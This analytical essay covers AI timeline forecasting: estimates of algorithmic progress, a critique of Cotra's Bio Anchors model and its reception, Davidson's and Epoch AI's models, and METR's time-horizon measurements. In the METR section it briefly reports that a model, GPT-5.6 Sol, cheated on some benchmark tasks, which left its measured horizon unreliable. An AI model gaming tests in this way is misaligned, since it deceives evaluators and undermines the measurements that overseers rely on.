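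Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure involves double counting. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys many more. The chips have trouble communicating, so utilization falls to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The company may record this as a 1.5-fold gain from better software. Outsiders who estimate compute from the company's growing number of chips have already counted the full increase, so if they also multiply by 1.5, they count the same gain twice. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it. Still, anyone who combines a company's own efficiency figures with outside estimates of its compute risks double counting.

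### Finding better algorithms takes compute

All these methods treat an algorithm as something that either exists or doesn't, and so leave out the computing power researchers need to find it, a need Moravec had noticed with his cart. Stockfish's developers test each change to the program by playing thousands of fast games, some lasting 30 seconds. By Hippke's figures, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 would need four days to examine as many positions as a good 2021 processor does in half a minute. Nobody could have developed Stockfish 8, which Hippke ran at 1990s speeds, in the same way on 1990s computers. Karpathy likewise tested his improvements to the digit reader in runs of a few minutes, each of which would have taken between three and twelve days in 1989.

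Some ideas don't help until models are big enough. Millidge notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, works for language models partly because they had become good enough to get some reward from the start. Epoch AI doubts that it would have helped GPT-2. Conversely, many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5. So a laboratory can't tell which ideas are good without running some of them at full size.

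In a remark that Willison (2024) quotes, Karpathy recalls that around 2011 progress seemed limited mainly by algorithms, and that he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. After GPT-3, he knew exactly what he would do with one. If he is right, forecasts based on computing power alone were of little use in 2011 but much more useful by 2021.

Hardware's direct share of past progress understates its importance, because slower hardware would also have meant fewer discoveries. But researchers with a fixed amount of compute would still have made some progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that algorithms favour large runs because developers were working on large runs. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that get more out of small ones. No experiment has tested this, since no leading laboratory has had to work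 with a fixed compute budget for long.

### Abilities that nobody has yet

Every rate of algorithmic progress in this section is measured on a task that some system could already do. The 44-fold gain on AlexNet's task is counted from 2012, after decades in which no program recognised images that well. A forecaster can't use the speed of improvement after that point to predict when a new ability will first appear.

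Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability in a model of AI research. Efficiency is how much an AI system gets done per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks. He estimates capability from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task can be, in human working time, before models fail half the time. That length has doubled about every four months since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software, following an earlier analysis. These measurements come closer to capturing new abilities than a fixed test does. But people have already completed and timed all the tasks, so the measurements provide little evidence about abilities that depend on an idea nobody has had.

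The software delay can sometimes be measured afterwards. If Hippke's 1997 date is right, ordinary desktops were fast enough that year to run a champion-level chess engine, and a program good enough to play at that level on them existed by 2016 at the latest, so the delay was at most 19 years. Hardly anyone noticed it, because by 2006 faster desktops had made up for weaker programs.

Nanochat allows a similar calculation for language. It trains for three hours on eight NVIDIA H100 chips, each capable of about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so it uses at most $9 \times 10^{19}$ operations. IBM's ASCI White, the fastest computer of 2000, could have done that many in under three months at its peak speed. On paper, the hardware for a GPT-2-level model existed 19 years before GPT-2. But programmers in 2000 had neither the Transformer nor a large collection of well-chosen web pages. Knowing that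 the cost of training GPT-2 would fall 600-fold after 2019 wouldn't have let them predict how long they would wait for either.

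## The Bio Anchors forecast of 2020 compared with what happened

Hardly any of these measurements existed in 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, needed a rate of algorithmic progress for her Bio Anchors forecast. She was estimating when somebody could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her estimate as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

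Cotra published her inputs, which makes the forecast easier to check than most earlier ones. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed it in 2026 and found most of the premises impressively accurate, the date about twenty years too late, and one input, algorithmic progress, badly wrong. His diagnosis holds up well for the years up to 2025. But his table of growth rates contains some mistakes, and he overlooks an assumption that mattered at least as much as the rate of algorithmic progress.

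### From a brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) started from the computing power needed to run a system, as Moravec had. Her central estimate for the brain was $10^{15}$ operations per second. She allowed a transformative model ten times as much, or $10^{16}$, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain's. Kurzweil had used the same figure in 2005.

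She then worked out how large such a network would be. A typical network performs between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time it processes an input. Cotra thought that between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second would be enough, since people speak about 2.5 words a second, react in about a quarter of a second, and have synapses that each pass on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives anything from 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, and she settled on about 30:

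$$\frac{10^{16}}{30} \approx 3 \times 10^{14} \text{ parameters}$$

This is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain, and more than 700 times the size of LLaMa-3.1-405B.

To get from the size of the network to the cost of training it, Cotra used the formula

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and $P$ is its number of parameters. $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples it needs, which grows with $P$. $H$ is the *effective horizon*, the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

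Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered every value from one second to several years plausible. The horizon is probably very short for a program that answers customer-service calls, because most of the training would go into producing sensible English, which a developer can check almost word by word even if a call lasts several minutes. But evolution may have shaped some human abilities over generations lasting many years, and a machine might need equally slow feedback to acquire them.

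The horizon makes an enormous difference. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, describes her model as needing about ten trillion rounds of training. If each round covers 100 seconds of experience, the total is

$$10^{16} \times 100 \times 10^{13} = 10^{31} \text{ operations}$$

and every tenfold increase in the horizon makes it ten times larger. Cotra therefore split this approach into three versions, by length of horizon, and added three other ways of estimating the requirement. These six are the "anchors".

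| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A child's brain growing up, adjusted upwards | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
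| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback over months or years | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the calculation in animals' nervous systems since they evolved | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these would be enough. The combined median is around $10^{35}$ operations, twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 took.

Counting training compute put the requirement far out of reach of existing hardware. Moravec's method, applied to a requirement of $10^{16}$ operations per second, would have given a date of 2011, when Japan's K computer reached that speed. Performing $10^{35}$ operations within a hundred days requires about $10^{28}$ operations per second, which is a trillion times faster. Cotra was right to count training compute, but the factor of a trillion depends heavily on the horizon and the size of her hypothetical network, and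 nobody has trained a network that large.

### Algorithms, prices and budgets

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image recognition. Paul Christiano, who advised her, thought the six areas in Grace's 2013 study were consistent with a halving time of 13 to 36 months.

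She then chose slower rates than Hernandez and Brown's, with the computing requirement halving every two to three years for most anchors. Researchers can work directly on a well-defined test such as image recognition, but they can't measure progress on training a transformative model until one exists. Such a model might also need advances in vision, language and movement, which could come separately. She expected many readers to disagree with her adjustment.

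She also capped how far algorithms could improve by 2100, at 2 orders of magnitude for the short-horizon anchor, 3 for the medium-horizon anchor and 5 for the evolution anchor.

Bio Anchors assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. It also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double about every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, roughly $200 billion. At its forecast price for 2025, $1 billion would buy $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

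The forecast covers only these quantities. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated compute as a key bottleneck to have something measurable to forecast. She expected her model to be too optimistic about the next few years, since data, testing or regulation might hold developers back even when they could afford the compute. For dates as far off as 2075, she expected it to be too pessimistic, because someone would probably have found a different route by then.

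### Checking the growth rates

Alexander took his comparison of forecast and actual growth from John Crox, who had updated Davidson's later model with Epoch AI's data. The table compares Alexander's figures with those in Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). Each number is a yearly multiple, so 1.4 means growth of 40% a year.

| Quantity | Old forecast, according to Alexander | Actual, according to Alexander | Actual, according to Crox |
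|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Price-performance | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of training run | Left out | 1.5 | Not listed separately |
| Compute supply | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 10.7 | 12 |

The 1.8 and the 2.4 are products of the other numbers in their column. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, but he seems to have mistakenly copied the figure for actual growth in compute supply. At that rate, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would have closed by 2042, a decade before Cotra's median. Crox gives about 2.5-fold a year for Davidson's original model, which is close to the 2.4.

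Alexander also says that the older forecasts ignored the length of training runs. This is misleading for Cotra, because her spending figure was the cost of the most expensive run, and a run that lasts twice as long on the same machines costs about twice as much. Alexander's 1.7 for spending is probably growth in the number of chips, since his 1.4 and 1.5 match Epoch AI's breakdown of large runs, where 1.4 is the growth in hardware speed. Multiplying his 1.7 by his 1.5 for run length gives 2.55, almost exactly Crox's figure for spending. Cotra's 1.4 for spending should therefore be compared with roughly 2.5. If 1.4 was her forecast for these years, Alexander's judgement that she came "pretty close" on spending is too generous.

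Crox's figures don't fit together perfectly. Spending growth of 2.5x and price-performance growth of at most 1.6x multiply to at most 4x, the bottom of his range for growth in compute supply. He acknowledges that Epoch AI's estimates for the two components don't quite match its estimate for the total.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for AGI once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. A more serious omission is that Crox also lowered the compute requirement from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ operations, a factor of 5,000. Epoch AI's numbers alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034, while the lower requirement alone would have moved it to 2032. Crox got that requirement by assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, an estimate he describes as hard to ground in evidence. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and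 after he allowed for slower growth in spending, his average was 2030. Crox himself attributes only about half the shift to faster growth.

### Twelve orders of magnitude at old and new rates

The effect of the growth rates on Cotra's date is easiest to see with a single gap. Suppose that the requirement is $10^{35}$ operations with the algorithms of 2020, that supply in 2020 is $10^{23}$, and that every rate stays constant. With the old rates, effective compute grows by a factor of $1.4 \times 1.3 \times 1.3 \approx 2.4$ a year, so the wait is

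$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 2.37} \approx 32 \text{ years}$$

which gives 2052, the year of Cotra's median. Replacing the old rates with Alexander's figures for actual growth gives these dates:

| Rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All old | 2.4 | 2052 |
| New algorithms, old compute supply | 5.5 | 2036 |
| Old algorithms, new compute supply | 4.6 | 2038 |
| All new | 10.7 | 2032 |

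Correcting the estimate for algorithms alone brings the date forward by 16 years, and correcting the estimate for compute supply alone brings it forward by 14. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 55% of the error in the growth rate and compute supply for 45%. Nearly all of the compute supply error comes from spending, including longer runs, while price-performance accounts for only 5% of the total error. On these figures, Alexander's claim that Cotra and Davidson "got killed on algorithmic progress" explains slightly more than half of the error in the growth rate.

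By the same calculation, if Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time unchanged, algorithmic progress would have been 1.7-fold a year and the date would have been 2045. Seven years of the 16-year difference therefore came from her cautious assumption that progress would be slower than they had measured. The other nine came from the measurement itself, which covered image recognition and turned out to be a poor guide to language models.

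### What the constant rates leave out

Cotra assumed that spending on the largest run would jump to $1 billion by 2025 and grow by 40% a year only after that. Her forecast required the computing power used in the largest run to grow about fivefold a year, from GPT-3's $10^{23}$ operations to $4 \times 10^{26}$ in 2025. Outside estimates for the largest runs of 2025 range from $10^{26}$ to $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, so her forecast for that year was very good. Her cost forecast was a little too high, since Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is about $400 million.

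*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with forecasts made in a 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million in 2023.

Algorithms improved much faster over the same five years than Cotra expected. Her halving time of two years for the medium-horizon anchor implies that the requirement would fall by a factor of less than six, but at threefold a year it fell by a factor of about 240. As Alexander says, the error in the part of the forecast that people can check was almost entirely in algorithms. The 45% that the constant-rate sum assigns to compute supply mostly concerns the years after 2025, when Cotra expected growth to slow much sooner than it has so far.

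The simple sum gives 2052 partly by coincidence. It leaves out the early jump in spending, which would make the date earlier, and the limits on spending and algorithms, which would make it later. The calculation below follows her model more closely but still uses a single requirement of $10^{35}$.

- By 2025, compute supply has risen by 3.6 orders of magnitude.
- By about 2040, it has risen by another 4.1, and spending has reached its limit of 1% of output.
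- By the same year, algorithms have contributed 3, the most she allowed for the medium-horizon anchor.
- The remaining 1.3 has to come from cheaper chips and economic growth, which takes about ten years.

This gives a date of about 2050. If algorithms improve threefold a year but still can't improve by more than three orders of magnitude, they reach that limit in 2026 instead of 2040. The date is still about 2050, because compute has to supply the other nine orders of magnitude either way. Without the limit, the date moves to about 2033.

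Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to present expectations. That is true only if the correction also removes the limit on that progress. Cotra's real model is more complicated than this imitation, since it spreads the requirement over a wide range and gives each anchor its own limit. Even so, the limit contributed at least as much to the error as the rate did. Threefold progress each year for six years adds up to 2.9 orders of magnitude, almost all the progress she allowed the medium-horizon anchor until 2100.

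Constant growth rates are also a poor guide to the years ahead. Reaching the requirement in 2032 at the new rates would take a single training run of about $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations, at around 50,000 times the cost of GPT-3. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars, so the run would cost hundreds of billions. Crox expects energy to become a serious constraint at about $10^{29}$ operations and data at about $10^{30}$. He also doubts that companies will spend close to a trillion dollars on training and running their models unless AGI looks very near. The 2032 date therefore depends on growth continuing at the new rates, which neither Cotra nor Crox assumed.

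### Yudkowsky and Karnofsky on borrowing numbers from biology

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a 2021 essay that no choice of inputs could make this kind of forecast work. The essay is a dialogue in which he argues with imaginary versions of Moravec in 1988 and Open Philanthropy in 2020. He says the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Of these, only the supply of computing power is easy to graph. Yudkowsky compares Moravec's focus on that graph and the retina to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

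He thinks biology provides almost no information about how much computation AGI will need. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. He argues that machines will use computation as differently from brains as they use energy, so counting the brain's operations is no more helpful than measuring its power. In his view, calculating how much computation evolution used, or how much it takes to train a brain-sized network, repeats the same mistake.

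Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, answers the point about watts in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as computers used more power, and had begun to recognise speech and images just as its power use came near the brain's. He thinks something like this has happened with computation. His reply is fair, since the brain comparison has some evidence behind it, but that evidence is much too loose to fix the computing requirement to within a few orders of magnitude.

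Karnofsky mainly argues that Yudkowsky misread the forecast's purpose. Cotra had written that by the time people can afford one route to transformative AI, somebody may well have taken that route or a cheaper one. Her estimate of the computing power required is therefore closer to a soft upper limit than a best guess, and better methods would only bring the date forward. Karnofsky writes in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on Cold Takes, that he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful.

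Cotra thought that leaving out cheaper routes to transformative AI biased her probabilities downward, but that other simplifications biased them upward. She recommended treating the result as a rough central estimate, so most readers were following her advice when they took 2052 as her best guess.

Yudkowsky doubted that the method gave even an upper limit, because a scaled-up network might never reach human level. He suspected that the exact GPT design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would level off not very far beyond GPT-3. This guess has not been strictly tested, because nobody has built a network that large and developers have since added new training methods. But it looks poor, since models based on the same design are already far more capable than GPT-3 despite being much smaller than a brain.

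His check on Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was much more successful. He pointed out that if the compute requirement halves only every two or three years, a network built with 2017 techniques should match GPT-2 with about twice GPT-2's compute, and 2006 techniques should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He found both ideas absurd. The comparison of LSTMs and Transformers by Gundlach and colleagues supports him, because even at $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations, far below GPT-2's scale, an LSTM needed 26 times as much compute as a Transformer.

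Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagree about Moravec. Yudkowsky counts Moravec's 2010 date as a failed forecast of strong AI. Karnofsky finds Moravec's 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020 impressive for its time, when most people thought nothing of the kind was remotely close. Moravec's 2010 date was only for hardware, and his date for human equivalence was 2028, so his forecast supports Karnofsky's view more than Yudkowsky's.

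Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's forecast did too, and Yudkowsky suggested that being able to adjust the rate of algorithmic progress had made that result easy to reach. Karnofsky replied that forecasts don't follow the rule very closely, and that his own median was forty years away. The forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's collection most often put it 16 to 25 years away. Karnofsky also notes that if AGI does arrive soon, "a few decades" will have been a fairly good answer for the past few decades.

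### Moore's law and fixed inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, even an extremely expensive method eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that it is still useful to work out what follows from them.

The simple sum shows how much the forecast depended on Moore's law. If price-performance had stopped improving in 2020 and the other old rates had stayed the same, the date would have moved from 2052 to 2066. With the new rates, it would move only from 2032 to 2034. Nostalgebraist was therefore right about the forecast as Cotra wrote it, especially since her limit on spending means that most of the progress after 2040 has to come from cheaper chips. Faster algorithms and larger budgets have made his objection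 much less important. His best point turned out to be a complaint he made almost in passing, that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things" and had based her algorithmic rate on a single paper about image recognition.

Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the model in 2022. Cotra had used a wide range of values for the compute requirement but single values for how quickly computing prices would fall and algorithms would improve. He thought this made the model overconfident, and that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. His version gave a median of 2036, with a 10% chance by 2025.

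A range for algorithmic progress would have helped, but only partly. The halving times of 13 to 36 months that Christiano took from the older evidence give dates from 2042 to 2053 in the simple calculation. Threefold annual growth means a halving every seven and a half months, well outside that range. A forecaster in 2020 would have needed to distrust the published measurements as well as allow for uncertainty around them. Hobbhahn had two more years of data, which made this easier.

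### Averaging the anchors

David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft in April 2020, mainly criticized how Cotra mixed several models, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. Alexander is less worried. He points out that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so a forecast using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date.

One critic of Alexander's retrospective replied that this is no defence. An economist might forecast growth of 2.5% after giving a 10% chance to the Second Coming and another 10% to aliens who share their technology. The two extremes might cancel out, but a finance minister would still question the other 80%. The evolution anchor raises similar doubts because most of its computation comes from nematode worms, whose nervous systems have little to do with how people became intelligent.

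The critic has a point about the evolution anchor, but that anchor had little effect on the median. It requires so much computation that it mainly affects the probability of a very late date. The middle of the distribution comes from the medium-horizon anchor, whose horizon is a guess whether or not Cotra counts worms in the evolution anchor.

The same critic thinks Yudkowsky was right that new methods would upset the calculation. Since 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more computation each time the model runs. GPT-5, for example, took only about two and a half times as much training compute as GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimate, while earlier models in the series had each taken roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers this a modest change in the trend, too small to count as the kind of breakthrough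 Yudkowsky expected.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because almost any new method can be counted as "algorithmic progress" after the fact. If reasoning models reach a given score with less training compute, a researcher can record the improvement as a higher rate of algorithmic progress, and Cotra's framework still appears to hold. This describes the past well, but it would have helped a forecaster in 2020 only if they could have predicted the rate without knowing about the new methods.

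### Did the date come first?

A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have determined Cotra's answer before she did the calculations. In the reader's view, a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have led her to change something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader considered this the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not deceit. In 2022 she moved her median forecast to 2040, mainly because she had thought and talked about the subject more. Opinion around her had moved in the same direction.

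Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less. He argued that only one study measured algorithmic progress in a form Cotra could use, so she had little room to choose a different rate, and that even a generous reading of that study would have given a date much too late. The simple sum supports his last point, since the unadjusted rate gives 2045.

The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 update contained about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of which was a straightforward increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. So other inputs to the model could have produced an earlier date. Another such input is the limit on algorithmic progress, and removing it has a larger effect than any reasonable choice among the rates published by 2020.

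Cotra could have reached an earlier date with defensible inputs, but this isn't evidence that she steered towards a late one. The reader admits that the suspicion is "worryingly difficult to properly falsify", and that Cotra updated her forecast before the largest shift in opinion, which ChatGPT's release caused. Her forecast of a $1 billion training run also counts against the suspicion. It was still nearly thirty times the superforecasters' median two years later, and someone who wanted to sound reasonable in 2020 would be unlikely to have chosen so high a figure.

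### The requirement remains untested

All these corrections concern how quickly developers approach the requirement. They don't show whether $10^{35}$ operations was the right figure, and how large the other errors appear depends on that figure.

Suppose Brockman and Huang are right that AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. After six years of 10.7-fold annual growth, effective compute would be about $10^{29}$ operations, so the true requirement would have been at most a millionth of Cotra's median. A 2020 forecast using that requirement and the old growth rates would have given 2036 or 2037. Correcting the requirement first would therefore remove about fifteen years of her error, and then correcting the growth rates would remove about ten. In the opposite order, the growth rates would account for about twenty years and the requirement for only six. Each input's share of the error depends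 on the order of correction, as it did with the change from LSTMs to Transformers.

METR's tests show that models can do tasks that take people seconds or hours, but nobody regarded the first models that could do the seconds-long ones as AGI. Alexander concludes that this rules out the shortest-horizon version of the anchor, and that a horizon between hours and months is more likely.

However, METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how long a developer has to wait for useful feedback during training. Her customer-service program would learn mostly from feedback on single words and then handle calls that last for minutes. A model trained with a short horizon might therefore manage tasks that take a person days, so long tasks in METR's tests don't imply a long horizon in training. Effective compute had also not reached the short-horizon anchor's median of $10^{31}$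 operations by 2026, even at the faster growth rate, so one would expect no AGI by then under Cotra's model.

Estimates of effective compute are too uncertain to test the forecast precisely. The total for 2026 assumes that algorithms improved threefold a year. It would be about a tenth as large if they improved twofold a year, and more than sixty times as large if they improved sixfold, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. Cotra's original worry that progress on existing tests might not carry over to a transformative model also still applies.

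The clearest evidence that Cotra's compute requirement was too high would be a system that people agree is transformative and that took much less effective compute. Evidence that it was too low will take longer to appear. If effective compute passes $10^{35}$ in the 2030s and machines still can't do most of what people do, then either the requirement was too low or the machines lack something other than compute.

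## Forecasting models since Bio Anchors

Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept the structure of Bio Anchors but made algorithmic progress depend on research effort instead of setting its rate in advance. Each improvement takes more effort than the last. AI supplies part of that effort, and its share grows as it learns to do more research tasks.

How far this feedback goes depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI already does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last if doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles efficiency, and progress slows if it less than doubles efficiency. Davidson therefore had to estimate the return on research as well as the compute requirement.

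Astral Codex Ten reports that his calculations moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Crox's update showed that the date was still very sensitive to the requirement.

METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This gives Davidson some evidence about the feedback itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating without more chips. The doubling rules out the strictest theories that a shortage of compute for experiments holds research back, but he thinks such a shortage could still appear later.

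### A requirement from scaling laws

Epoch AI's direct approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed in 2023, takes the requirement from language models instead of the brain. It starts from a scaling law, a formula for a model's average error $L$ in predicting text:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of training text. $E$ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are avoidable error, and they measure how much evidence each word fragment gives an ideal judge trying to tell the model's writing from a person's. The smaller this error, the more text the judge needs. Barnett and Besiroglu reason that if even an ideal judge can't tell a model's scientific papers from a person's, the model could do the work of writing them. The compute needed to train such a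 model is therefore an upper limit on the compute needed to train one that can do this work.

The difficulty estimate now depends mostly on the length of the text. With the constants that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, training must take at least $10^{36}$ operations before a judge who wants odds of 20 to 1 needs more than 1,000 word fragments. Each tenfold increase in length adds about 6.5 orders of magnitude to the compute required. If effective compute grows by nearly 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, as in Epoch AI's recent figures, each such increase delays the forecast date by five and a half years.

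The method also has to allow for people being much worse than ideal judges. By the same formula, an ideal judge would need only about two dozen fragments to recognise a model with the size and training text of LLaMa-3.1-405B, but the participants in Jones and Bergen's tests often failed after a whole conversation. If people need ten times as much text as an ideal judge, the computing requirement falls by 6.5 orders of magnitude. The default settings of Epoch AI's interactive version gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033, but changing either of these two guesses could move that date by many years.

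### METR's time horizons

METR's method rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and it needs no estimate of required compute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, and the task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's *time horizon*. For GPT-5 it was 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people.

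The forecaster then picks the horizon $H^*$ at which an ability would arrive and extends the trend from the present horizon $H_0$:

$$\text{wait} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2 \frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings. That is 30 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 52 months if it doubles every seven, as METR first estimated. Setting the target at ten working years instead of one adds only 13 months at the faster rate. The date therefore depends much more on the doubling rate than on the threshold, unless no finite horizon is enough.

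Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR still fits a steady exponential, which matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. It doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because the data show no slowing and small changes in them would therefore greatly change the estimated final level.

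ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift a forecast date by about five months at a four-month doubling time.

A steady doubling time may hide uneven progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows the shape of the curve for tasks that take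 months, and a forecast of human-level AI depends on that part.

The task set also has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes an extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these measurements robust.

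Even so, recent forecasts have more often been too slow than too fast. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. By March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The old seven-month doubling time implied about 6.4 hours for that model, but the confidence interval for its result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this one result didn't prove that the trend had changed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better but were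 still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can usually check the answers, which isn't true of most jobs. A forecaster who uses the trend to predict when a job will be automated therefore has to guess how much longer horizons are on METR's tasks than on real work.

Estimates of that gap vary widely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts horizons on random internal tasks at AI companies at a half to a third of METR's, with no sign that the gap is growing quickly. On software tasks that are especially cheap and easy to check, it puts horizons at about 20 times METR's, whereas Redwood Research had expected four times.

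In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap, using data on internal work from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, his benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work. Naam reconstructed METR's measurements from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, instead of using them directly. This may account for much of the difference, since Huxiu's 80% figure for GPT-6 was only 70 minutes.

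If real work always lags METR's chart by a factor of 33, it is five doublings behind, or 20 months at the recent pace. But if the gap keeps widening, as Naam believes, real work has a longer doubling time than the chart shows, and the error grows with every year of the forecast.

Some direct tests support the doubters. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR updated its evaluations in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update has much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of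 the designs useful. Choosing what to test is a large part of AI research, so this weakness matters more for the feedback loop than a low score on most other tasks would.

### The AI Futures models

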